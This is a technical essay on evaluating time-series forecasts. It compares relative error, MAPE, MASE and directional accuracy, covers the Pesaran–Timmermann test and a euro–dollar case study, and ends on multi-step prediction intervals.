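Relative error depends on the level of the series because it compares a forecast with a baseline that predicts zero at every step. That baseline misses by the full actual value each time, so its error is the denominator. Zero is a very poor forecast for a series that stands at 100, and A's score of 0.0366 means that repeating the last value gives 3.7% of the error of forecasting zero. If the analyst subtracts 100 from every value, so that the series measures the change since the origin, A's relative error becomes exactly 1 and B's becomes 0.546, which are their values of Theil's U.

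Changing the units does not affect relative error or MAPE, but changing the zero point does. If the temperature is 10°C and the forecast was 12°C, the percentage error is 20%. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 50°F and 53.6°F, and the error is 7.2%. Percentage errors make sense only for quantities with a natural zero, such as sales or deaths.

Even when a series has a natural zero, its relative error may be low only because its level is high compared with its changes. Suppose a share index moves unpredictably by about 1% a day. Over a seven-day horizon, the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, then has a typical relative error of about 0.02. Reaching this "98% accuracy" on the index therefore requires no skill. A model that scores 0.02 on the index and 0.15 on daily deaths may well be useful only for forecasting the deaths.

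A simulated epidemic in *rfBLT* shows the same effect within one series. Infections peak at about day 108, and the simulation adds noise of the same absolute size on every day. ARIMA's median relative error was 0.33 for forecasts from day 85, when infections were still climbing, and 0.09 from day 114, just after the peak. Some of the improvement comes from dividing by larger numbers, but the published scores do not show how much. Comparing models on forecasts from the same day avoids this problem. From day 85, the new method's median relative error was 0.17, about half of ARIMA's.

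Two models scored on the same window have the same denominator, so the ratio of their relative errors depends only on the errors. B's score divided by A's is 0.546 at either level. This ratio can also be compared across series, but Hewamalage and colleagues point out that it depends on how good the baseline is on each series. A ratio of 0.55 against the naive forecast is easy to reach on strongly seasonal sales but would be very surprising on share prices.

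The root relative squared error removes the level another way, by subtracting the mean of the actual values before squaring them in the denominator. In the running example it gives 1.97 for A and 1.07 for B, and adding 900 changes neither score. Both scores exceed 1 because the implied baseline is 103.25, the mean of the four future values, which no forecaster could have known at the origin. Hewamalage and colleagues also list a measure that divides the squared errors by the sum of the unsquared actual values. That measure depends on the units, so recording sales in cents instead of euros would multiply it by ten.

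### Late steps and quiet windows

Squaring the errors gives late steps even more weight than pooling absolute errors does. In the running example, it raises step 4's share of A's total from 46% to 63%. For the naive forecast on a random walk, the last four steps of a twelve-step horizon contribute 54% of the expected squared error, and the first step contributes 1.3%. A model could therefore double its error at step 1 without visibly changing its relative error over the horizon.

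The denominator creates a different imbalance when the analyst averages relative errors over windows. For example, in a busy week of an epidemic with 8,000 cases a day, model C misses by 400 a day and model D by 800. In a quiet week with 500 cases a day, C misses by 100 and D by 50.

| | Busy week | Quiet week | Average of the two | Both weeks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's relative error | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.051 |
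| D's relative error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

D has the lower average, although its misses add up to 850 and C's to 500. Pooling sums the squared errors and the squared actual values over both weeks before dividing, which makes C's score clearly better. A hospital that has to provide beds should prefer the pooled score, because the number of patients determines how many beds it needs. Someone watching for the start of a new wave may care more about the quiet week.

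Leaving errors undivided does not work when the series have different scales. Armstrong and Collopy cite a re-examination of a forecasting competition with 1,001 series, five of which almost entirely determined how the methods ranked on root-mean-square error.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

Suppose a model misses by 8 in each of five windows. The baseline misses by 10 in four of them and by 2 in the fifth, where the series happened to end close to its starting value. The ratio of the model's error to the baseline's is 0.8 in four windows and 4 in the fifth.

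| Summary over the five windows | Model against baseline | Baseline against model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Median of the ratios | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Ratio of the total errors | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The same ten errors make the model 44% worse than the baseline, 10% worse, 20% better or 5% better, depending on how relative error is calculated. With the ordinary mean of the ratios, each method comes out worse than the other when the other's error is in the denominator. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) warn about this reversal in *Forecast Error Measures*. The geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root, avoids it because ratios of 1/2 and 2 cancel exactly.

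The geometric mean also has weaknesses. One perfect forecast makes it zero, regardless of the errors in the other windows. It also gives better scores to methods with many tiny errors and a few enormous ones. Davydenko and Fildes compare two sets of simulated errors with the same variance, one normal and one with much heavier tails. The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.69 in favour of the heavy-tailed errors, although the two sets are equally good under squared error. The distortion shrinks quickly if each ratio compares average errors over several forecasts instead of single errors.

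The median is robust to extreme ratios but doesn't show how bad the worst windows are. *rfBLT* computes one relative error per window and compares the models by their medians. With 49 windows, a model could fail completely in 24 of them and keep the same median. Reports should include a mean or a high percentile alongside the median, because failures tend to cluster around turning points, where forecasts often matter most.

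When all the windows come from one series, the ratio of total errors is usually the best main figure. The errors are already in the same units, so they can be summed without first taking a ratio in each window, and a single window where the baseline happens to be very accurate cannot dominate the result. In the example, the ratio is 40/42, which is the actual reduction in total error of about 5%.

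These choices also matter on real data. An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (2013), examined demand forecasts for 412 products of a European maker of household and personal goods. Software produced 6,882 one-month-ahead forecasts, and the company's experts adjusted 4,779 of them. The table covers the adjusted forecasts. AvgRelMAE is the geometric mean, over products, of the experts' mean absolute error divided by the software's.

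| Measure | Software | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The experts' adjustments made the forecasts almost a fifth worse as measured by MAPE, but improved them on the other measures. The most damaging upward adjustments tended to fall in months with low demand, when dividing by a small actual value inflates the error. A manager who tracked only MAPE might have told the experts to stop adjusting the forecasts.

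Such disagreements become rarer as the number of series grows. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 forecasting methods on economic and demographic series by six measures. With 18 annual series, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.34, and with 90 series it was 0.68. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a larger study, finds that the average ranking of methods differs only slightly between measures. With only two or three series, the measures may still rank the methods differently.

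Armstrong and Collopy also checked whether each measure ranked forecasting methods consistently across different subsamples of series. The share of forecasts that beat the naive method was the most consistent measure, with an average correlation of 0.70 between rankings, and root-mean-square error was the least, at 0.20. Root-mean-square error scored low at least partly because the subsamples mixed series of different scales, so the result is not a reason to avoid it on a single series. Counting wins is consistent because it ignores the size of the errors, so it can favor a method that is slightly better in most windows but much worse in the rest.

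### The argument over MASE

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced MASE because existing scale-free measures often failed on ordinary data. They compared several measures on a competition series with repeated values, monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant. Zeros and repeated values made many of the scores infinite or undefined, and only MASE was usable on all three series. They also point out that dividing the error at each step by the naive error at that step gives ratios with infinite variance and no defined mean. Because the naive error can be arbitrarily close to zero, the average of these ratios does not converge as more forecasts are added.

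In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) supports MASE because it suits the standard test of whether two models differ in accuracy. The test requires losses with a finite mean and variance. MASE divides all the errors on a series by the same number, so the scaled errors keep the statistical properties of ordinary absolute errors. Franses simulated the test 10,000 times for each of two designs. The test statistic followed its expected distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but not for percentage errors or ratios to the naive error.

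Both simulated designs centre the series on zero, which is close to the worst case for percentage errors. The denominator never comes near zero on a share index in the thousands, so this objection matters little there. The objection to step-by-step ratios is more general, because almost any series can return to its previous value. Franses's argument supports plain absolute error as much as MASE, since on one series they differ only by a constant factor.

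Davydenko and Fildes criticise MASE for using the arithmetic mean to combine scaled errors across series. Suppose a model's error is half the naive method's on one series and twice it on another. The scaled errors, 0.5 and 2, have an arithmetic mean of 1.25, which makes the naive method look better. They regard this as a bias in favour of the benchmark and recommend the geometric mean, which gives 1. They add that the naive method's error can be very small on a short training series, and dividing by it then produces extreme scores.

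Whether the ordinary mean of 1.25 is biased depends on what the errors cost. If the naive method misses by 10 on both series, the model misses by 5 and 20. A company that pays for every unit of error would pay for 25 units with the model and 20 with the naive method, so the model is worse for that company, as the ordinary mean indicates. The geometric mean measures the factor by which a method typically changes the error. It suits a researcher who wants to generalise about methods and has no reason to treat a unit of error on one series as equal to a unit on another. Small denominators are a problem for both means.

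For multi-step forecasts, a more common mistake is to conclude from a MASE above 1 that a model is worse than the naive forecast. The denominator is the naive forecast's average one-step error on the training data, but the numerator includes errors from many steps ahead. In the running example, even the naive forecast has a MASE of 1.63. On a random walk with normal shocks, the naive forecast's average error grows with the square root of the step, so its MASE over a twelve-step horizon is about 2.4. In that case, a model with a MASE of 1.5 would be much better than the naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest computing the denominator from naive forecasts over the same number of steps, but admit that this complicates the measure. It is simpler to report the naive forecast's own MASE next to the model's.

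### Which forecast each measure rewards

The best single number to forecast depends on how it will be scored, even when the forecaster knows the exact probability of every future value. The mean of the distribution minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises expected absolute error and MASE. When the distribution is symmetric, the mean and median are equal, so the same forecast is best under all three measures.

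Percentage error favours low forecasts. For a forecast of 100, an actual value of 80 gives an error of 25%, while an actual value of 120 gives 17%. A forecast of zero can never have an error above 100%, but the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. Forecasters have known about this asymmetry for some forty years, as Hyndman recounts in *Errors on Percentage Errors* (2025). It matters in practice because the measure is widely used. Gneiting cites three surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which 44 to 52% of respondents in businesses and organisations used absolute percentage error.

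Gneiting proves that when a measure multiplies each error by a weight that depends only on the actual value y, the best forecast can be found by applying the weight to the distribution of y instead. Absolute percentage error is absolute error with weight 1/y, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. The best forecast is therefore the median of a distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the original density of y. If y is spread evenly between 10 and 50, the best forecast is √(10 × 50), or about 22, although the mean and median of y are both 30.

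Sales, case counts and other positive quantities often have a long upper tail. A common model for them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. The table gives the best forecast for a lognormal value with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.5.

| Measure averaged over many forecasts | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.133 |
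| Absolute error or MASE | 1.000 |
| Absolute percentage error | 0.779 |
| Squared percentage error | 0.687 |
| Error divided by the forecast | 1.284 |

If the outcome is lognormal with median 1 and log standard deviation 0.5, its mean is e^(0.5²/2) = 1.133. The forecast that minimizes expected absolute percentage error is the median of the distribution obtained by multiplying the density by 1/y and rescaling it. This lowers the mean of log y by the log variance, 0.25, so the best forecast is e^(−0.25) = 0.779.

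Forecasting low can greatly reduce percentage error. A forecaster who always reports the true mean, 1.133, has an expected percentage error of 50%. Reporting 0.779 instead cuts it to 38% without any better information about the future, but raises the expected squared error by 34%. A new model whose MAPE is a quarter lower than ARIMA's may therefore only be forecasting lower.

Whether the analyst fits a baseline to logarithms or to the original values matters for the same reason. As Davydenko and Fildes note, fitting a model to logarithms and exponentiating its output produces a forecast suited to absolute error, in this case the median. A model fitted by least squares to the original values estimates the mean. Given the same information about the distribution, the first would have an expected percentage error of 43% and the second 50%.

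In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset value, which forecaster scored best depended on the error measure. One forecaster knows the process and reports its true mean each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist's MAPE was about an eighteenth of the informed forecaster's. When Gneiting divided the errors by the forecast instead of the observed value, the optimist scored best. The pessimist also had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error favours the median over the mean. Reporting the median lowered the informed forecaster's absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast should either announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

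The distortion grows with uncertainty about the future value. If that value is lognormal with log standard deviation s, the forecast that minimizes expected absolute percentage error is the median times e^(−s²). At s = 0.02, roughly the uncertainty in a share index over a week, this forecast is a negligible 0.04% below the median. At s = 0.5, it is 22% below. In a random walk on the log scale, s² grows in proportion to the horizon, so if the optimal forecast is 4% below the median at step 1, it is 24% below at step 7.

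Symmetric MAPE, which divides by the average of the forecast and the actual value, is still biased, but toward high forecasts. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 80 has an error of 22% and a forecast of 120 has an error of 18%. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* recommends the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. This measure gives equal weight to forecasts of double and half the actual value, and the best forecast for a lognormal value is its median. It requires every forecast and every actual value to be positive.

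Relative error over a horizon also favors low forecasts, and how strongly depends on how the actual values at different steps move together. With one step, it is the absolute percentage error, and the optimal forecast in the example is 0.779. The optimum is the same for any horizon if all the actual values in a window rise and fall in lockstep, because the ratio is then the same as for a single value. If the steps were independent and very numerous, the highs and lows would average out within each window, and the optimum would approach the mean, 1.133. Recursive forecasting is usually closer to the lockstep case, because a series that is unexpectedly low at step 3 tends to be low at step 4 as well.

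The best forecast also depends on how the analyst combines the windows. Pooling all the squared errors before dividing makes the mean the best forecast again, because the denominator is then the same for every model. Taking the median over windows, as *rfBLT* does, moves the best one-step forecast in the example to about 0.95, close to the median of the distribution. Averaging relative errors over windows favors models that forecast low, so a paper that does this should also report the average signed error, which would show whether the winning model forecast low.

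## Mean directional accuracy: when the sign of the change is right

A forecast can have a small relative error and still predict a rise when the series falls. For some decisions, the direction matters more than the size of the error. A trader who buys euros expecting them to strengthen will usually profit if they do, whether the forecast was off by 1% or 5%. Mean directional accuracy (MDA) scores only whether the predicted direction was correct.

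### From the origin or from step to step

For a window with origin t, the directional accuracy at step q is

DA(q) = 1 if sgn( y(t+q) − y(t) ) = sgn( ŷ(t+q) − y(t) ), otherwise 0

The sign function, sgn, gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. MDA at step q is the average of DA(q) over all windows, so a seven-step horizon gives seven MDA values.

Another version compares the sign of the actual change from each step to the next, y(t+q) − y(t+q−1), with the sign of the predicted change, ŷ(t+q) − ŷ(t+q−1). The running example has only one window, so the hits below are counts over its four steps.

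| Step | Actual change from origin | B's change from origin | Actual change from previous step | B's change from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | +4 | +6 | +3 | +2 |
| 4 | +6 | +8 | +2 | +2 |

Forecast B gets the direction right at 4 of 4 steps when changes are measured from the origin, but at only 3 of 4 when they are measured from the previous step, because the series dipped from 102 to 101 while B kept rising. The dip doesn't matter to an investor who buys at the origin and sells at step 4, but someone who wants to know when an epidemic will turn needs the step-to-step version. Drift and Holt forecasts are straight lines, so they miss every turn inside a forecast window.

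When MDA is scored on changes from the forecast origin, the scores at neighbouring steps overlap heavily. On a random walk without drift, the change over seven steps has the same sign as the change over six about 88% of the time. High MDA values at seven steps are therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent successes.

Some papers use a third version, which compares the forecast with the previous actual value. *A new hybrid approach for crude oil price forecasting* (2020) defines direction this way for one-step forecasts, where it matches direction from the origin. At later steps, this version uses data from after the origin. In the running example, A's forecast for step 2 is 100, below the actual 102 at step 1. The formula would count this as a correctly predicted fall, although A predicted no change.

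### Flat forecasts and ties

When the signs must match exactly, forecast A scores 0 of 4 because its predicted change is always zero, which is correct only if the series ends exactly where it started. ARIMA had an MDA of only about 0.03 to 0.05 on the S&P 500 in *rfBLT* for the same reason. A model that predicted the wrong direction 95% of the time would be very useful because a user could reverse its forecasts, but reversing a flat forecast doesn't change it.

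Other tie rules give the same forecast very different scores. The crude-oil paper and *How does node centrality in a financial network affect asset price prediction?* (2023) multiply the actual change by the predicted change and count a hit if the product is zero or more. The naive forecast then scores 100% on every series. The Python library statsmodels counts a change as "up" if it is above zero and puts everything else in the other class, so a flat forecast is in effect a forecast of a fall.

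| Forecast | Relative error | Signs must match | Product zero or more | Up or not up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 99.9 | 0.0374 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Flat at 100 (A) | 0.0366 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Flat at 100.1 | 0.0357 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Flat at 150 | 0.4531 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Trend (B) | 0.0200 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Moving the flat line from 100 to 100.1 barely changes the relative error but raises the strict score from 0 to 4 out of 4. Such offsets often arise by accident. For example, the flat line from simple exponential smoothing rarely equals the last observation exactly, so its forecasts nearly always have a direction, while naive forecasts never do.

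The simplest remedy is to give a flat forecast half a point. A then scores 2 of 4, which is what a coin toss would score on average. Half credit needs no settings, but a forecast of 100 still scores differently from one of 100.1.

A dead band removes that gap by treating changes smaller than a threshold as "no change". With a threshold of 1.5, the actual series is up, unchanged, up and up. The flat lines at 100 and 100.1 now both score 1 of 4, and B scores 3 of 4. But the scores depend on the threshold, and a fixed threshold matters less as the horizon grows. If a random walk has a daily standard deviation of 1%, a band of ±0.5% contains 38% of one-day changes but only 15% of seven-day changes. Widening the band in proportion to the square root of q keeps this share constant. For a trader, the cost of a trade is a natural threshold.

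The analyst can also keep "no change" as a separate class and report the count for each combination of forecast and outcome. Suppose a model gives a flat forecast in 80 of 100 windows, predicts a direction in the other 20, and is right in 14 of those. Its MDA is 14% under strict matching and 54% with half credit. A user deciding whether to act on the model's directional forecasts would rather know that there were only 20 and that 70% of them were right. Half credit is a reasonable default for the main figure, provided the paper also reports how many forecasts were flat.

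None of these remedies penalises the flat line at 150, because MDA ignores the size of the error. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives a similar example, in which a series rises by 0.5 in every period. A forecast change of −0.5 misses by 1 and always gets the direction wrong, while a forecast change of +100.5 misses by 100 and always gets the direction right. *The surprising simplicity of forecasting quantum chaotic many-body dynamics* (2026), which uses the step-to-step version of MDA, also reports mean absolute error for this reason.

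### How much a forecast can score without skill

A model with no directional skill has an expected MDA of 50% only if rises and falls are equally common, or if the model predicts each of them half the time. If a series rises 60% of the time, always predicting a rise scores 60%, and randomly predicting a rise 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% on average. Many studies nevertheless compare MDA with 50%. Guérin (2019), for example, gives 0.5 as the expected success ratio for exchange-rate forecasts with no directional accuracy, though he also applies a formal test.

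*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) compares its models with two better baselines. One always predicts the more common direction, and the other predicts that the latest direction will continue. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of rises and the share of falls that a model predicts correctly. A model that always predicts a rise gets all of the rises and none of the falls, so its balanced accuracy is 50% regardless of how often rises occur.

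Even on a series with equal numbers of rises and falls, a trivial rule can score far above 50%. If the values are independent and scattered symmetrically around a fixed mean, forecasting the mean gives the right direction from the origin 75% of the time, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. Smoothing can instead make changes continue in the same direction. Successive daily changes in a seven-day moving average of a random walk share six of their seven shocks, so predicting that the average will keep moving in its latest direction is right 83% of the time at step 1, even though the direction of the random walk itself is unpredictable. An MDA of 75% or 80% may therefore be no better than a simple rule would score, because of how the data behave or how the analyst prepared them.

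Drift raises the score further at long horizons. Suppose the daily changes in a share index are independent and normal, with mean μ = 0.04% and standard deviation σ = 1%. The change over q days then has mean qμ and standard deviation σ√q, so

P(rise over q days) = Φ( qμ / (σ√q) ) = Φ( √q × μ/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so a rise becomes more likely as the horizon lengthens.

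| Horizon in trading days | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% |
| 7 | 54.2% |
| 21 | 57.3% |
| 252 (about a year) | 73.7% |

Always predicting a rise achieves these expected scores, and no forecaster can do better on average if past data contain no further information. An MDA that rises with the horizon therefore does not by itself show that a model is good at long-range forecasting.

In *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, Christoffersen and Diebold (2006) show that when the expected return is not zero, predictable changes in volatility make the signs of returns partly predictable. With the drift above, the chance of a rise over seven days is 58% in a calm period with a daily standard deviation of 0.5%, but 52% in a turbulent one with a standard deviation of 2%. Knowing this does not improve a forecaster's MDA, because the best prediction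 is a rise in both periods. It would help only if the forecaster stated the probability of a rise and the analyst scored that probability.

### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, allow for the base rate by calculating how often a forecast with no skill would be right. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the hit rate P, the share of the n windows in which the forecast and actual directions agree.
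2. Compute a, the share of windows in which the series rose, and b, the share in which the model predicted a rise. If the two were independent, the expected hit rate would be P* = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).
3. Compute two variances. V(P) = P*(1 − P*)/n is the variance of the hit rate, and V(P*) = [ (2a − 1)² b(1 − b) + (2b − 1)² a(1 − a) ]/n + 4ab(1 − a)(1 − b)/n² allows for the fact that a and b are themselves estimates.
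4. Compute PT = (P − P*) / √( V(P) − V(P*) ). With no skill and independent windows, PT follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

The table applies the test to two invented sets of 100 windows.

| | Series rises 60% of the time | Series rises 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rise, actual rise | 47 | 66 |
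| Predicted rise, actual fall | 23 | 4 |
| Predicted fall, actual rise | 13 | 24 |
| Predicted fall, actual fall | 17 | 6 |
| Hit rate P | 64% | 72% |
| Expected without skill, P* | 54% | 66% |
| Always predicting a rise | 60% | 90% |
| PT | 2.24 | 2.19 |

Both results are significant, but in the second case the model is right much less often than a forecast that always predicts a rise. The test shows only that the predicted and actual directions are related. The second model doesn't help someone who wants the most hits, but its predicted falls do contain information, since the series fell after 20% of them and after only 6% of its predicted rises.

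PT is very close to √n times the correlation between the predicted and actual rises and falls. Its maximum with 100 windows is 10.05. The Economics Network reports this value for an artificial forecast with a mean squared error of 44,558, so that forecast must have predicted every direction correctly. Another forecast had a mean squared error of only 11.2 but a PT of 0.75, which is no evidence of directional skill.

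The statistic is undefined if all the forecasts, or all the outcomes, have the same direction, because the formula then divides by zero. This rules out a drift forecast that always points upwards and, in software that counts a flat forecast as "not up", an ARIMA model whose forecasts are flat in every window.

Multi-step forecasts cause a more serious problem, because the test assumes independent outcomes and successive forecast windows overlap. On a random walk with a seven-day horizon, successive windows move in the same direction 83% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if they were independent. The forecast directions also tend to come in runs, and two unrelated series with long runs can easily agree for a long time by chance.

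Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-category Variables*, measured the effect by simulation and proposed a correction, which they published in a journal in 2009. With a true correlation of zero and an autocorrelation of 0.8, the 1992 test commonly indicated skill in 20 to 30% of samples instead of the intended 5%. The correction codes each rise as 1 and each fall as 0, then regresses the actual directions on the forecast directions and on past values of both. A significant coefficient on the current forecast means that the forecast adds information beyond the recent directions. With standard errors that also allow for serial correlation, the false positive rate was close to 5%, except in samples of 20, where it was nearer 10%.

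The correction can reverse a conclusion. Pesaran and Timmermann examined 1992–2005 survey forecasts of the range in which US economic growth would fall. The original test gave strong evidence that the current-year forecasts had predictive value, but most of the corrected statistics were not significant. In *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014) find that the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test also produce too many false positives, and propose a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data.

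### Weighting hits by the size of the move

MDA counts a correctly predicted move of 0.1% as much as one of 10%. Suppose a series rises by 1 in each of nine windows and falls by 12 in the tenth. A forecast that always predicts a rise has an MDA of 90%, but a trader who bought every time would have lost 3 overall.

Directional value, which Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2009), in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts*, proposed, weights each hit by the size of the actual move. As a share of all movement, it is

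DV(q) = Σ |y(t+q) − y(t)| × DA(q) / Σ |y(t+q) − y(t)|

where both sums run over the windows. In the example, it is 9/21, or 43%. The same weighting applied to B's step-to-step directions in the running example gives 7/8, or 87.5%, compared with 75% unweighted, because the only move B missed was the smallest.

The formula does not use the size of the forecast. Blaskowitz and Herwartz consider this an advantage because one absurd forecast cannot dominate the result, but it also means that the flat line at 150 still scores 100%. Directional value also has a base rate. For the share index with a daily drift of 0.04%, always predicting a rise gives a directional value of about 57% over seven days, compared with an MDA of 54%.

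Directional value (DV) is closely related to profit. If a trader buys one unit when the forecast is up and sells one when it is down, the profit before costs is the total size of the correctly predicted moves minus the total size of the others, or (2 × DV − 1) times the total movement. In the example, the profit is (2 × 9/21 − 1) × 21 = −3. A study that reports both directional value and the profit from this rule therefore reports nearly the same result twice.

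### The euro–dollar study

Forecasts of the euro–dollar exchange rate can show whether error and directional accuracy lead to different conclusions on real data. In *Forecasting errors, directional accuracy and profitability of currency trading* (2016), Costantini, Crespo Cuaresma and Hlouskova used monthly data from 1980 to 2013. They scored forecasts for the 48 months from January 2010 to December 2013, at horizons of 1 to 12 months, and re-estimated every model on a sliding window.

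Their models were mostly vector autoregressions, which forecast several series jointly from the past values of all of them. One set of models used money supply, output and interest rates. The other replaced money supply and output with share indices and leading economic indicators, to capture international capital flows. The researchers also tried 13 ways of combining the forecasts. The most successful method reduced the many similar forecasts to a few common factors, called principal components, and weighted these by regression.

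The naive forecast was the benchmark for errors. Because it has no direction, the benchmark for directional accuracy and directional value was a random walk with drift. The table gives the results for the principal-components combination of the first set of models. The Sharpe ratio is the annual return divided by its standard deviation, calculated here for a rule that buys or sells according to the forecast direction.

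| | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error divided by the naive forecast's | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| MDA | 45.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| MDA of random walk with drift | 47.9% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Directional value | 52.0% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Sharpe ratio of best benchmark rule | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

At twelve months, the combination had a slightly larger error than the naive forecast but predicted the direction correctly in 35 of 48 months. With the second set of models, it was right in 37 months, and its error was 6% larger than the naive forecast's. At six and twelve months, the gains in MDA and directional value were significant at the 5% level, but no difference in error was significant at any horizon. Guérin found a similar pattern for other currencies. His methods differed little in the size of their errors, but one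 predicted the direction correctly up to 73% of the time for the Canadian dollar and 77% for the yen.

A model can do better on direction and worse on error if it exaggerates the changes it predicts. Suppose the expected change is +1%, with a standard deviation of 5%, and the model forecasts +3%. Its expected squared error is 25 + (3 − 1)² = 29, compared with 25 + 1² = 26 for the naive forecast, but it gets the direction right 58% of the time. A forecast has a lower expected squared error than the naive forecast only if its predicted change has the same sign as the expected change and is less than twice as large. Because MDA depends only on the sign, dividing all this model's predicted changes by three would leave its MDA the same and cut its expected squared error to 25. A forecaster with a good MDA and a poor relative error can therefore try shrinking the predicted changes by a factor estimated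 on the training data.

The benchmarks also differed in strength. The naive forecast of exchange rates is very hard to beat on error size, whereas the random walk with drift predicted the twelve-month direction correctly less than half the time. Part of the 29-point lead in MDA comes from that weak benchmark.

The 48 forecasts are also much weaker evidence than 48 independent forecasts would be, because the test period contains only four twelve-month windows that do not overlap. The 13 combinations used the same underlying models, but their twelve-month MDAs ranged from 25% to 73%, and the plain average of the forecasts scored 33%. A few long swings in the exchange rate could produce differences this large by chance.

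Costantini and colleagues strengthened their study by using a bootstrap test that accounts for the many models they tried. But the test's resampling parameter of 0.9 normally means blocks averaging about 1.1 months. That may suit monthly changes, but it is far too short for overlapping twelve-month changes, so the reported significance at long horizons is probably overstated. When they left out the financial crisis, the combined forecasts did significantly worse. They conclude that the crisis data helped to estimate the models, but the result could also mean that the gains depended on one unusual episode.

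The profits were also modest. The combination's Sharpe ratios were significantly higher than those of the best benchmark rules at six and twelve months, but they were below 1, which some currency investors regard as a minimum. The profits are not independent evidence for the directional results, because the return from this trading rule follows almost exactly from the directional value.

### When the right direction loses money

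Moosa and Vaz (2015), in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, argue that a correct direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. For example, a forward contract fixes a price today for delivery on a later date, so its profit depends on whether the currency ends above or below that price, not on whether it rises. Costantini and colleagues also tested a trading rule that buys when the forecast is above the forward price and sells when it is below.

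Suppose a currency stands at 100, the forward price is 103 and the currency ends at 102.

| Forecast | Trade | Predicted direction | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | Buy at 103 | Right | −1 |
| 99 | Sell at 103 | Wrong | +1 |

The forecast of 104 also has the smaller error, 2 compared with 3, so neither relative error nor MDA would have identified the profitable forecast. Measuring direction from the forward price instead of the current price would have identified it.

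In most of the evidence, directional accuracy is still a better guide to profit than the size of the error. Moosa and Vaz estimated three models for 45 currency pairs and found that profit was more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with error size. The Economics Network cites a 1991 study by Leitch and Tanner with the same result. Some of that correlation follows from the trading rules, which use the forecast's direction but not the size of its error.

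Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, developed tests for small samples with serial dependence and applied them to euro–dollar forecasts from a survey of economists. The forecasts were accurate and profitable in some cases but did not beat a simple time-series model.

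## How multi-step prediction intervals are built

Relative error and directional accuracy both apply to a single predicted path. A prediction interval adds a range around each step of that path, and its nominal level is the stated probability that the future value will fall inside the range. If the series in the running example is a random walk whose shocks have a standard deviation of 2, the naive forecast's 95% interval runs from 96.1 to 103.9 at step 1 and from 92.2 to 107.8 at step 4.

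*Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of uncertainty in a time-series forecast: future random shocks, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process will continue as before. The standard formulas for prediction intervals account only for the random shocks. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) notes that intervals from ordinary regression are usually better, because they at least allow for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients.

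Unlike a prediction interval, a confidence interval estimates where the average outcome lies. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift of a random walk from 100 past changes with a standard deviation of 2. The estimate has a standard error of 0.2 per step, so at step 4 the 95% confidence interval for the expected value is the forecast ± 1.6. The prediction interval also includes four future shocks and is about ± 8.0. A forecaster who used the confidence interval as a prediction interval would find the actual value inside it only about 30% of the time. With more data, the confidence interval would shrink towards zero width, while the prediction interval would narrow only to about ± 7.8. A Bayesian credible interval for the mean also leaves out the future shocks.

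### Formulas for ARIMA and Holt's method

If the errors are normal, the 95% interval at step q is

ŷ(t+q) ± 1.96 √V(q)

where V(q) is the variance of the step-q forecast error. For an ARIMA model, V(q) depends on the response weights ψ(j), which give the effect of a shock of size 1 on the series j steps later. By step q, the first future shock has had q − 1 steps to work through the series, the second q − 2, and the last none. The shocks are independent, so their variances add:

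V(q) = σ² (1 + ψ(1)² + ψ(2)² + … + ψ(q−1)²)

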